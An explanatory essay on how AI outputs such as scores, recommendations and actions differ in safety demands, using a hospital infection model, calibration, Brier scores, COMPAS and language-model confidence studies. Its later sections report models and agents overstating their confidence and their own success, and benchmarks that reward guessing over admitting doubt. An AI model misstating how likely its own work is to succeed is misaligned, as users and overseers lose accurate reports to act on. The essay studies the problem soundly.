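# Scores, recommendations and actions: how safety requirements change with what an AI system outputs

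## Scores, recommendations and actions: what separates them

An artificial intelligence (AI) system takes in data and produces an output, which may be a number, a sentence, a picture or an instruction to another machine. Outputs differ in how much they leave for a person to do. A forecast of a 70% chance of rain leaves the listener to decide whether to take an umbrella. A navigation app chooses a route, but the driver can still take a different one. A spam filter moves a message out of the inbox before its owner has seen it. All three could use similar statistics, but a mistake does different damage in each, and different people can notice it.

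The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, sorts outputs in a similar way, into "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions". The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) explain each term. A prediction is an estimate of an unknown value from known ones. A recommendation suggests a specific action, product or service. A decision is a choice the system makes that takes effect without human intervention. Content is new text, images or sound, and it can overlap with the other three categories. For example, a paragraph of text can state a likelihood or recommend an action, and if software executes the text, it can carry out the action.

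Three terms are enough for most purposes. A *score* is an estimate of how likely or how large something is, with no indication of what to do about it. A *recommendation* is an option proposed to a person, so it includes a judgement about benefits and drawbacks, even if nobody wrote it down. An *action* takes effect in the world without a further decision by a person.

### One patient, three outputs

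A hypothetical hospital runs a model on the records of all its inpatients. The model has learned from past patients which patterns of temperature, blood tests, age and recent surgery tended to come before a serious infection. For one patient, it estimates a 12% chance of a serious infection in the next two days.

In the first version of the example, the hospital displays only the 12% on her chart. Her doctor sees it, examines her and decides what to do. In the second, the chart displays a recommendation to start antibiotics, which the doctor may follow or override. In the third, the system itself sends the order to the pharmacy, the pharmacy prepares the drug and a nurse gives it. People still handle the drug, but nobody is responsible for checking whether the patient should have it.

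To turn a score of "12%" into "start antibiotics", the hospital needs a threshold, the score above which it prefers treating to waiting. If its threshold is 10%, it recommends antibiotics. A second hospital, with the same model and the same patient, might set the threshold at 20% and advise waiting, without either hospital having made an arithmetical mistake. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) describes a recommendation as the result of "a normative mapping from predictions to actions", and notes that many different recommendations can fit identical predictions. "Normative" means that the mapping depends on a view of what matters and how much, which patient records cannot supply.

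Any threshold produces two kinds of mistake. Suppose 40 of 1,000 patients in the first hospital will develop a serious infection if nobody treats them. This 4% is the *base rate*, or how common the event is before anyone looks at a particular patient. The model scores 30 of the 40 above the threshold and misses the other 10, who are *false negatives*. It also flags 96 of the 960 patients who would have stayed well, who are *false positives*. So of the 126 patients it flags, about one in four would develop an infection without treatment.

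If the same model were used where the base rate is 1%, and it一 caught the same share of infections and wrongly flagged the same share of other patients, it would find 15 of the 20 infections among 2,000 patients and raise 198 false alarms. Only about one in fourteen flagged patients would develop an infection. The model would still tell the two groups apart equally well, but there would be fewer infections to find and more patients without one to flag wrongly.

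### Models, language models and agents

People use the word "model" both for the part that calculates and for the whole product. The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines them separately. An AI model is a program, often one that has learned from data, that processes inputs and generates outputs. An AI system combines one or more models with other components, such as a user interface or a content filter, into something people can use. In the hospital, the model produces the 12%, and the rest of the system determines whether that number appears on a chart or triggers an order.

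A language model learns from large amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. By predicting one token after another, it can write an answer, a plan or a computer program. In a sense, everything it produces is a prediction about text. A model may give "antibiotics" a 95% probability of being the next word in a sentence, but this doesn't mean that the patient has a 95% chance of having an infection or of being helped by antibiotics.

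Older designs separated prediction from choice. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), a review of how the two terms have changed, describes one classic picture of an AI agent in which the model only forecast the likely effects of different actions and a separate part chose among them. People now rely on language models to do tasks and make decisions directly. A language model that reads a patient's chart and writes "start antibiotics" gives a recommendation without first giving a score. Some estimate of the risk may be implicit in the advice, but the doctor has no number to compare with what later happens to patients.

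An *agent* is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, receives the result and chooses the next action. It acts through *tool calls*, which are pieces of structured output that the software executes, such as a message to send or a record to change. A hospital agent might look up a patient's allergies, check which antibiotics the pharmacy has in stock, order one and write a note in the chart, with each step depending on the result of the last.

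### The four stages of automation

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) offers a framework for deciding which functions of a system to automate, and how far. It splits a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and implementing that decision.

The hospital example includes all four stages. Monitors and laboratory machines send temperatures and blood counts to the record, which is acquisition. The model combines them into a score of 12%, which is analysis, and a system that outputs only a score stops there. Recommending "start antibiotics" is decision selection, and sending the order to the pharmacy is implementation.

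Recommendations fit this scheme slightly awkwardly, since a person still makes the final decision. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (2025), which applies the four stages to office work, nevertheless classifies decision support tools that give recommendations as decision automation, while a dashboard of sales figures counts only as presenting information. This seems right, because a tool that gives a recommendation has already compared the options, even if a person then compares them again.

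A system can also automate one stage without automating the others. A pump that delivers a drug at the rate a doctor has set automates implementation but not selection. Another system can automate analysis completely and selection hardly at all. Parasuraman and colleagues therefore paired their stages with a scale of ten levels, which Calero Valdez, Heine and colleagues (2024) describe in *The European Commitment to Human-Centered Technology* as running from manual operation to full autonomy. A hospital that automates the four stages to four different degrees has no single level of automation.

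### The type depends on what happens next

The format of an output doesn't determine whether it is a score, a recommendation or an action. Suppose the hospital's software orders the drug whenever the model's number is above 10%. The model still outputs "12%", but the number now works as an action because no person decides whether to give the drug. According to the Commission's guidelines, recommendations likewise become decisions when a system applies them automatically. In *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union treated a credit score as a decision in itself when it plays a determining role in whether a bank lends.

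An agent may write a complete tool call, with the drug, dose and patient filled in, and the software may hold it until a doctor clicks "approve". Until then, the tool call is a recommendation, even though it looks like a command.

Some outputs are harder to classify. A chart that turns red above 10% is close to a recommendation, because someone chose that threshold and a doctor will probably take the colour as a nudge, even though the hospital has not advised anyone to do anything. An order that goes out after ten minutes unless a nurse cancels it is an action, because it takes effect if nobody responds. If a pharmacist reviews each automatic order on its merits, the order is a recommendation to the pharmacist, even though the doctor never saw it.

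A person's decision can also come before the output. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) grades agents by the user's remaining role, and at its lowest level the agent acts only when the user explicitly invokes it. A doctor who types "order the usual antibiotic for bed nine" has already made the choice, and the agent mainly has to get the order right. The agent would also be acting if the doctor typed "treat whoever needs it", but it would need far more judgement because it would have to choose the patients and their treatment.

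For this reason, it helps to classify the whole arrangement, not just the software. Albright describes four settings, from least to most reliant on algorithms: people decide without an algorithm; they see a prediction; they see a prediction and a recommendation; or a rule determines the outcome. The same model could be used in any of the last three. The scheme doesn't account for whether people use their power to refuse. A hospital where doctors can reject the software's advice but never do would still be classified as one that uses recommendations. Its doctors may be showing automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output without checking it, and the advice then works much like an order.

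### What each output has to get right

An *alignment demand* is a condition that an output and its setting must meet for the output's use to serve the people it is meant for. These demands grow from scores to recommendations to actions.

| Output | In the hospital | What it adds to the demands |
|---|---|---|
| Score | The chart shows 12% | The estimate must be accurate |
| Recommendation | The chart advises antibiotics | The advice must also weigh the costs of each kind of mistake and the effects of the options |
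| Action | The system orders antibiotics | The order must also have authority behind it, reach the right patient correctly and on time, and leave a way back |

Checking whether a predicted probability of 12% is accurate takes a large group of patients, because any one patient either develops the infection or does not. If the prediction is accurate, about 12% of the patients who receive it should develop the infection. Statisticians call this property calibration.

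For a recommendation, the hospital must weigh the harm from each kind of mistake as well as whether antibiotics would help this patient. A false positive means giving her a drug she doesn't need, with its side effects, and a false negative may mean a dangerous delay. The 12% score doesn't show whether antibiotics would help, because her most likely infection might be one the drug does not treat, or she might be allergic to it. Two patients with the same score can need opposite advice because the score measures risk, not how treatment would change that risk.

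An action needs all of this, plus several things that have nothing to do with estimates. Someone with the authority to do so must have allowed the system to order this drug for this kind of patient. The order has to name the right patient and dose, and it has to arrive while it is still useful, not ten minutes after the doctor has placed the same order by hand. There should also be some way to undo it, and the hospital can cancel an order only until the nurse gives the drug. *Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* (2025), a review of language models in chemistry, has a similar list for automated laboratories, where it says autonomy should be visible in "action authority, feedback, recovery, and constraints". The review grades systems that only call software below those that control equipment. This is sensible in a laboratory but would mislead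 in a hospital, where a system can cause a patient to be given a drug just by adding an entry to a database.

An accurate score is neither necessary nor sufficient for good advice. If the patient's true risk is 18%, the model's 12% is a poor score, but with a threshold of 10% the advice is the same. A small error matters more when the score is near the threshold, at 9% or 11%, because it can change the advice. Even a very accurate score can lead to bad advice if the threshold is wrong.

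### Where error can enter

Things can go wrong at six points between the patient's record and her treatment: the target, the estimate, the threshold, the reader, the execution and the feedback.

The *target* is the event that the model learns to predict. Hospital records contain laboratory results and doctors' diagnoses and prescriptions, but no definitive record of who had a serious infection. If the developers treat an antibiotic prescription as the sign of an infection, the model learns to predict prescribing, and it will give low scores to the sort of patient whose infections doctors tend to miss. Even with a sound target, the *estimate* may be inaccurate, perhaps because a sensor has failed or because the patient is unlike anyone in the training records.

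An outdated *threshold* is harder to notice. The hospital may have chosen 10% when it used a mild drug. If it switches to a harsher one and nobody reconsiders the threshold, much of the advice can be wrong even when every score is accurate.

The *reader* of a score can also make mistakes. A doctor may dismiss 12% as a low number, or read it as the chance that the patient is infected now when it refers to the next two days. The same doctor is also best placed to catch an earlier mistake, such as a temperature on the chart that the patient plainly does not have. When a system acts directly, no one reads its output before it takes effect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, rates agents a heightened risk because their autonomy makes it harder for people to intervene before a failure causes harm.

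*Execution* can fail even when every earlier step was correct. For example, the order may go to another patient with the same surname, or a unit error may multiply the dose by ten.

*Feedback* is what the hospital learns afterwards, and treatment makes it harder to interpret. If a patient with a score of 12% receives antibiotics and stays well, the hospital can't tell from her record whether the drug prevented an infection or she was never going to get one. If developers retrain the model on such records and count her simply as a patient who stayed well, the new model may give similar patients lower scores.

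## What makes a score trustworthy

Calibration has a short formal definition. Let S be the score that a patient receives, and let Y be 1 if she develops a serious infection and 0 if she does not. A model is calibrated if, for every score s that it gives,

P(Y = 1 | S = s) = s

The left side is the probability of infection among patients whose score is s. If 100 patients have a score of 12% and the score is right, there will usually be between 6 and 18 infections. A hospital with only 100 such patients could not tell whether their true risk was 9%, 12% or 15%.

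Calibration is separate from the ability to rank patients by risk. Ranking is usually measured by the area under the curve (AUC in medical papers, often AUROC in machine-learning papers). This is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops an infection has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 is perfect. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so if a software fault halved every score in the hospital, the AUC would stay the same even though every probability would be wrong.

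Whether accurate rankings or accurate probabilities matter more depends on how the score is used. A hospital with one free intensive-care bed needs to know which patient is at greatest risk, so a correct ranking is enough. A doctor weighing a drug's side effects against a 12% risk needs that figure to be accurate.

### Rewarding honest probabilities

The Brier score measures both properties at once. It is the average, across patients, of the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better.

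Its main attraction is that it rewards honesty. Suppose a forecaster believes that a patient's risk is q and reports r. With probability q the infection happens and the penalty is (1 − r)². Otherwise the penalty is r². The expected penalty is therefore

q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r² = q(1 − q) + (r − q)²

The forecaster controls only the last term, which is smallest when r equals q. If the true risk is 12%, honestly reporting 12% gives an expected penalty of 0.106, and reporting 30% gives 0.138.

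Not every sensible-looking penalty favors honest reports. If the hospital averaged the plain differences without squaring them, an honest report of 12% would have an expected penalty of 0.21, while a report of 0% would have one of only 0.12. The forecaster would therefore do best by telling doctors that their low-risk patients faced no risk. Statisticians call a rule a *proper scoring rule* if honest reports get the best expected score. The argument assumes that q does not depend on what the forecaster reports, so it can fail when the report affects the outcome.

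The table below compares three imaginary models on 1,000 patients, of whom 40 develop an infection.

| Model | What it states | Calibrated? | AUC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 4% for everyone | Yes | 0.50 | 0.0384 |
| Sorting | 22% for 100 patients, of whom 22 develop an infection; 2% for the other 900, of whom 18 do | Yes | 0.73 | 0.0348 |
| Inflated | 60% for the same 100 patients; 10% for the other 900 | No | 0.73 | 0.0550 |

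The constant model is perfectly calibrated, but a doctor who knew the base rate would learn nothing from it. The inflated model has the worst Brier score of the three, but someone who has seen enough outcomes can turn it into the sorting model by relabelling its 60% as 22% and its 10% as 2%. Relabelling can't improve the constant model, because it gives every patient the same number.

### Expected calibration error and its blind spots

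Most models give many different scores, with few patients at each one, so researchers group similar scores into bins. In each bin, they measure the gap between the average predicted probability and the share of cases that turned out positive. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of cases in each bin.

In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to pick 100 unsettled conjectures from geometric analysis that it gave itself at least an even chance of resolving, and to state a probability for each. They then had the model attempt them. After they removed conjectures that were already settled or had no clear true-or-false statement, 87 remained, and the model resolved 9 of these.

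| Stated probability | Conjectures | Average stated | Share resolved | Gap × conjectures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 0.525 | 0.048 | 20.0 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 0.621 | 0.053 | 10.8 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 0.724 | 0.176 | 9.3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 0.825 | 0.375 | 3.6 |
| 90–99% | 1 | 0.900 | 0.000 | 0.9 |

The last column adds up to 44.6, and dividing by 87 gives an ECE of 0.513. On average the model's probabilities were about 51 percentage points too high. Its Brier score of 0.351 was worse than the 0.25 it would have got by predicting 50% every time.

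The model's ranking was much better than its probabilities, with an AUROC of 0.714. It resolved 4 of the 17 conjectures to which it gave a probability of at least 75%, and only 5 of the other 70. A mathematician could reasonably have used the ranking to decide where to start. However, nine successes are few, and they were not independent, because one argument settled two linked problems and another settled three.

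ECE misses several kinds of flaw in a model's scores. It is zero for the constant model in the hospital. Opposite errors inside a bin can also cancel. If patients with a score of 11% have a true risk of 19%, and an equal number with a score of 19% have a true risk of 11%, then a bin running from 10% to 20% has an average score of 15% and an infection rate of 15%. The bin's gap is zero even though the model ranks the two groups in the wrong order. ECE also gives the most weight to the most common scores. In a hospital where nine patients in ten have a risk near 2%, a model could be badly wrong about the remaining tenth, the patients the doctors are worried about, and still have a small ECE.

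### Calibrated overall, wrong for a group

A model can be calibrated for a hospital as a whole and still be wrong for groups of patients within it. Suppose it gives 1,000 patients a 12% risk of infection, and half of them have just had surgery. If 100 of the 500 surgical patients and 20 of the other 500 develop an infection, the overall rate is 12%, as predicted. But the rate is 4% among the other patients and 20% among the surgical patients, whose risk the model greatly understates.

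The remedy is to require calibration within each group: P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = g) = s, where G is the patient's group. Miscalibration within groups is also a concern in criminal courts. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on judges and risk assessment instruments, notes that treating women like men may overstate women's likelihood of reoffending. It also found that very few validation studies of these instruments report calibration at all.

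Calibration within groups is still a modest requirement. A model that gave every surgical patient a score of 20% and everyone else 4% would meet it without distinguishing between any two surgical patients.

### COMPAS and the arithmetic of error rates

Some American courts use COMPAS, a risk assessment instrument, to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, in which Angwin, Larson and colleagues compared the scores of several thousand people in Broward County, Florida, with their records over the next two years. Among defendants who did not reoffend, 45% of Black defendants had received a medium or high score, compared with 23% of white defendants. ProPublica concluded that the instrument was biased against Black defendants.

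Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a score meant about the same thing for both groups. In ProPublica's data, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants with medium or high scores reoffended. Both sides used the same records, and both calculated correctly.

Alexandra Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why the two findings go together. Four quantities are involved:

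- p is the base rate, here the share of a group who reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who reoffend.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of people who reoffend whom the instrument failed to flag.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people who do not reoffend whom it flagged anyway.

Of the whole group, the instrument correctly flags a share p × (1 − FNR). For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiplying these gives the wrong flags as a share of the whole group, and dividing by 1 − p gives them as a share of those who do not reoffend:

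FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If an instrument has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4 in two groups with different base rates, its false positive rates will differ even if nobody treats the groups differently. In a group of 1,000 people with a base rate of 50%, 500 people reoffend and the instrument flags 300 of them. Those 300 are 60% of all its flags, so it also flags 200 of the 500 people who do not reoffend, a false positive rate of 40%. In a group of the same size with a base rate of 30%, it flags 180 of the 300 who reoffend and 120 of the 700 who do not, a false positive rate of about 17%.

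An instrument's designers could equalise false positive rates across groups, but then either a flag would imply a different probability of reoffending in each group, or the instrument would miss different shares of the people who reoffend. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores without a cutoff between high and low. Unless the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect, a score calibrated within each group cannot also have the same average across groups both for people who reoffend and for people who do not.

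The dispute is about whose complaint matters more. A person who was never going to reoffend can object to facing a higher chance of a wrong flag because of the group they belong to, while a judge can object to a flag that means a 60% chance of reoffending for one defendant and 45% for another. Statistical analysis can't settle this, but better prediction reduces the harm of either choice. If the PPV in the example rose to 0.9, the false positive rates would fall to about 7% and 3%.

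### The wrong target

All of these calculations use the recorded outcome as if it were the true one. ProPublica's records showed new charges rather than new crimes. If police arrest one group more readily than another for the same conduct, that difference affects the base rate and every error rate that depends on it.

The best-known example of a wrong target comes from health care. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, studied a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to pick patients for an extra-care programme meant for those with the greatest health needs. The algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost, on the assumption that sicker people cost more.

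The score predicted cost well for both Black and white patients. But the health system spent about $1,800 less a year on a Black patient than on an equally sick white patient, partly because Black patients had less access to care. Black patients therefore had to be sicker to reach the same score. At the score that led to automatic enrolment, they had about 26% more chronic conditions than white patients. The researchers calculated that closing this gap would raise the Black share of automatically enrolled patients from 18% to 47%.

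The researchers found the problem by comparing the scores with how ill the patients were. No test of calibration against cost could have found it, because the scores predicted cost accurately. When the researchers worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted health as well as cost, the disparity fell by 84%. A hospital whose infection model had learned from prescriptions would need a similar check against evidence that doesn't depend on which patients the doctors chose to treat, such as laboratory cultures.

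### What a language model's confidence refers to

A language model's score usually estimates the probability that the model's own answer is correct. One common way to get this estimate is to ask the model to state its confidence, as in "I am 80% sure". Another is to combine the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens of its answer.

The probability a model assigns to an answer's tokens can depend heavily on the prompt, so it isn't necessarily a better measure of what the model believes than the confidence it states. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) compared the two measures in five small open models: Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen3.5 9B and Ministral 3 8B. Kim and Kang kept each answer fixed and changed only the text before it. The answers had an average token probability of 15% after a bare question and 73% after the prompt that had originally produced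 them. Token probability also became better at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones, with its AUROC rising from 0.57 to 0.76, compared with 0.70 for stated confidence. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, changing the prompt reversed which measure ranked answers better.

In machine translation, *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (2026) found no significant correlation between the two measures. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a signal in the models' internal activity of whether an answer was accurate, but the models' stated confidence did not match it. Steering the stated number towards that signal improved calibration by a factor of four to seven. This suggests that some of the problem is in how models express confidence, and that the information needed for a better number is often there.

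Training after the first stage seems to be part of the cause. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026), a position paper, reviews earlier findings that base models, which have only learned to predict text, are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. It also reports that training them to follow instructions and give answers that people rate highly makes their calibration worse, even when accuracy improves. Many tests add to the problem by giving zero for both a wrong answer and "I don't know", so a model that is 20% sure can expect 0.2 points from guessing and none from admitting doubt.

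Developers can train for calibration instead. *ConfTuner* (2025) adapts a proper scoring rule to the words in which a model states its confidence, so that a model whose answers are right 66.7% of the time does best by stating 67%. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested another method, CalibSFT. In one test, the researchers had a model answer each question several times, took the most common answer and averaged the confidence the model had stated for it. CalibSFT cut the expected calibration error of these averages from 17.6 to 9.7 percentage points on questions like those in training. On unfamiliar questions, it cut the error from 30.5 to 18.2 points, which is still large enough to matter to a doctor.

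It is hard to tell how much of this work reaches the models people use. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the public reports for nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Most of the evidence comes from outside testers.

### Confidence on hard questions

Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) presents 2,500 very difficult academic questions. Every model tested at release had an accuracy below 10% and a calibration error above 80%. The exam's calibration measure gives extra weight to large gaps between confidence and accuracy, so these figures are not directly comparable with ECE. The questions were also chosen because several leading models had got them wrong, which is bound to make models look more overconfident than they are on ordinary questions.

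Some of the official answers were wrong as well. *HLE-Verified* (2026) corrected faulty questions and answers and retested seven models on the text-only questions.

| Model | Accuracy, corrected exam | Calibration error, original exam | Calibration error, corrected exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 48% | 56 | 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47% | 40 | 32 |
| GPT-5.2 | 43% | 45 | 36 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 39% | 55 | 46 |
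| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 38% | 66 | 57 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 36% | 56 | 46 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 29% | 73 | 63 |

The exam itself accounted for 7 to 10 points of each model's apparent miscalibration. The remaining error was still large, and accuracy alone did not explain it. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 answered almost the same share of questions correctly, but Gemini's calibration error was 17 points higher.

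ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, some of which nobody could answer without having been in a particular place on a particular day. Someone who guessed among the four options and said "25%" each time would get a Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103. Five of the 15 models did worse than the guesser, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worst, at 0.367. Its confidence was nearly always either close to 25% or above 80%. A human volunteer, with internet access and one minute per question, scored 0.105.

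Newer models can be much better calibrated than this on some tasks. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) found that Llama 4 Maverick was 29 points more confident than its accuracy justified, while the gap for GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from July 2026, was 0.1 points. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) had models read values from charts. GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was 98% and its accuracy 97%. Gemini 3.1 Pro was equally confident but got 84% right, and Claude Fable 5 was underconfident, with 89% confidence and 97% accuracy.

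A matching average is weaker than calibration, as the constant model in the hospital shows. On the portraits, GPT-5.6 Sol was only 8.5 points more confident when it was right than when it was wrong. A good result on one task also does not guarantee a good result on another. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, from the same model family, overstated its chances on open conjectures by 51 points. A hospital that wanted to use a language model's confidence would have to test it on the hospital's own patients and questions.

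### Forecasting events

Forecasting tournaments avoid the problem of faulty answer keys, since participants give probabilities for events that have not happened yet. Metaculus runs a regular tournament for bots that use language models to research questions and make forecasts. It scores them with a logarithmic rule, which is also proper. In spring 2026 it compared 65 of its own bots, all with the same prompt. The bot using GPT-5.1 came first, followed by those using Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, but the differences between them were within the margin of error.

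Metaculus also compares a team of the ten best bots with ten professional forecasters. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals led by 20 points per question. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that their lead had shrunk to 0.26 points, far too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935). *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result on another benchmark, though that benchmark's human experts last made forecasts in 2024.

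These scores combine calibration with the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. A near-tie means the bots' probabilities were about as good overall as the professionals'. It doesn't necessarily mean that events the bots put at 70% happened 70% of the time. The near-tie also came from a team, and four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points.

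### Agents' forecasts of their own success

Agents do much worse when they forecast their own success. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had agents fix problems in real software projects, then asked a second agent running on the same model how likely each fix was to work. Over 100 tasks, GPT-5.2-Codex put the chance of success at 73% on average, but only 35% of its fixes worked. The figures were 77% and 22% for Gemini 3 Pro, and 61% and 27% for Claude Opus 4.5. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) also found that agents on long, specialised tasks overestimated their results on average.

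Reading the proposed fix did not help the models rank the tasks. All three did slightly better before anyone had attempted the tasks, though the differences were small enough to be chance. Kaddour and colleagues suspect that a plausible-looking fix draws attention away from how hard the task is. In one case, the reviewing agent gave a one-line fix an 85% chance of working. When the researchers told it to look for bugs instead, it found that another part of the program would discard the new data. It lowered its estimate to 25%, and the fix did fail. Across all the tasks, this instruction reduced expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude Opus 4.5.

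*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) recommends using agents' stated confidence only to rank cases unless someone has rescaled it against real outcomes. Kaddour and colleagues rescaled the GPT-5.2-Codex forecasts and brought their ECE, the usual measure of calibration, down to a very low 0.01. But rescaling does not change the order of the forecasts, and their AUROC was only 0.58. An engineer with time to check ten of the fixes would do little better by choosing the ten with the lowest forecasts than by picking ten at random.

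## How a score becomes a recommendation

To turn a 12% risk of infection into advice, a hospital has to compare the harm from two mistakes. Let C_FP be the harm from a false positive, here an unnecessary course of antibiotics, and C_FN the harm from a false negative, an infection left untreated. Both must be measured in the same unit, such as days of illness. Correct decisions count as zero.

Let p be the patient's probability of infection. Treating her is a mistake only if she would have stayed well, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. Waiting is a mistake only if she develops an infection, so its expected cost is p × C_FN. Treatment is the better choice when

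p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP

Adding p × C_FP to both sides gives p × (C_FP + C_FN) > C_FP. Dividing by the sum of the costs then gives the threshold, t:

p > t = C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a missed infection is nine times as bad as an unnecessary course of antibiotics, the harms are 9 and 1, and the threshold is 1/(9 + 1), or 10%. If it is only four times as bad, the threshold is 1/(4 + 1), or 20%. The table gives the expected harm of each option for a patient with a score of 12%.

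| Costs (C_FP and C_FN) | Threshold | True infection rate at a score of 12% | Cost of treating | Cost of waiting | Advice | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 9 | 10% | 12% | 0.88 | 1.08 | Treat | Treat |
| 1 and 4 | 20% | 12% | 0.88 | 0.48 | Wait | Wait |
| 1 and 9 | 10% | 6% | 0.94 | 0.54 | Treat | Wait |

In the last row, the score is twice the true rate, so the hospital recommends treatment when it should recommend waiting. For every 100 such patients, treatment results in a loss of 94 units, compared with 54 for waiting.

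### Who sets the costs

Someone has to choose the ratio of costs in the formula. It could be the company that sells the software, a hospital committee or the treating doctor, and they may well disagree. A committee worried about resistant bacteria will count the harm to future patients. A patient who once had a severe reaction to an antibiotic would give more weight than the committee does to the harm of a needless course. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi ask whether the threshold for "high risk" in criminal courts should be lower for violent crimes than for others, which also depends on the ratio of costs.

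A doctor who sees only "start antibiotics" can't tell whether the score was 11% or 70%, or what ratio the hospital used. If the chart also showed the score, the threshold and the ratio, she could redo the calculation in her head when she thought the ratio was wrong for a patient.

Sometimes people set a cutoff without choosing a ratio. From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's education department ran a Dropout Early Warning System, which estimated each middle-school student's chance of finishing high school on time. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) reports that the system used a cutoff of 78.5%, with a margin of about three percentage points on either side, so it labeled a student high-risk if their estimated chance was below roughly 75.5%. The department advised schools to attend to those students first.

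Taken at face value, this means a student got priority once the chance of not graduating on time passed 24.5%. By the formula above, that cutoff would make sense if overlooking a student who won't graduate on time were about three times as bad as giving priority to one who would have done so anyway. But the department had picked the cutoff to balance the number of students in each category, so the three-to-one ratio was a by-product. Teachers had little chance of noticing the ratio. According to Route Fifty's *Takeaways from our investigation into Wisconsin’s racially inequitable dropout algorithm* (2023), schools received a list of names twice a year with a green, yellow or red label beside each.

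### High risk and high benefit

The threshold formula also contains an implicit assumption about how well the treatment works. Suppose an untreated infection causes 12.5 units of harm, the drug's side effects cause 1 unit, and the drug prevents 80% of infections. For a patient who would otherwise develop an infection, treatment prevents 10 units of harm on average and causes 1, a net benefit of 9. The 9 in the hospital's ratio is therefore the net harm that treatment would have avoided, not the full 12.5 units caused by an infection.

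If resistance spreads and the drug prevents only 40% of infections, treatment saves 5 units and loses 1, so the net gain falls to 4 and the threshold rises from 10% to 20%. A patient at 12% should now wait, although her risk has not changed.

The drug may also work better for some patients than for others. Let r₀ be a patient's risk without the drug and r₁ her risk with it. If L is the cost of an infection and h is the cost of the side effects, treatment is worthwhile when

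(r₀ − r₁) × L > h

Suppose a patient has a 12% risk, and the drug would prevent 80% of infections of the kind she is likely to get. Her risk would fall by 9.6 points, a benefit worth 1.2 units, which outweighs the harm from side effects. Another patient has a 30% risk, but her likely infection is mostly resistant, and the drug would prevent only 10% of such cases. Her risk would fall by 3 points, worth about 0.4 units, so the drug would do her more harm than good. A hospital that treated its highest-risk patients first would still treat her before the first patient.

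The difference r₀ − r₁ is a causal quantity, because it compares what would happen to the same patient under two options. Her record can contain the outcome of only one. However accurately a model predicts who develops an infection, the hospital still needs a fair comparison between treated and untreated patients to estimate the difference, ideally from a randomised trial.

Wisconsin's scores show how much the two kinds of knowledge can differ. The system was good at identifying students at risk. Perdomo and colleagues found that, among about 215,000 students who had received scores in eighth grade, nearly 97% of those labeled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of those labeled moderate-risk and fewer than 70% of those labeled high-risk. The AUC was 0.80.

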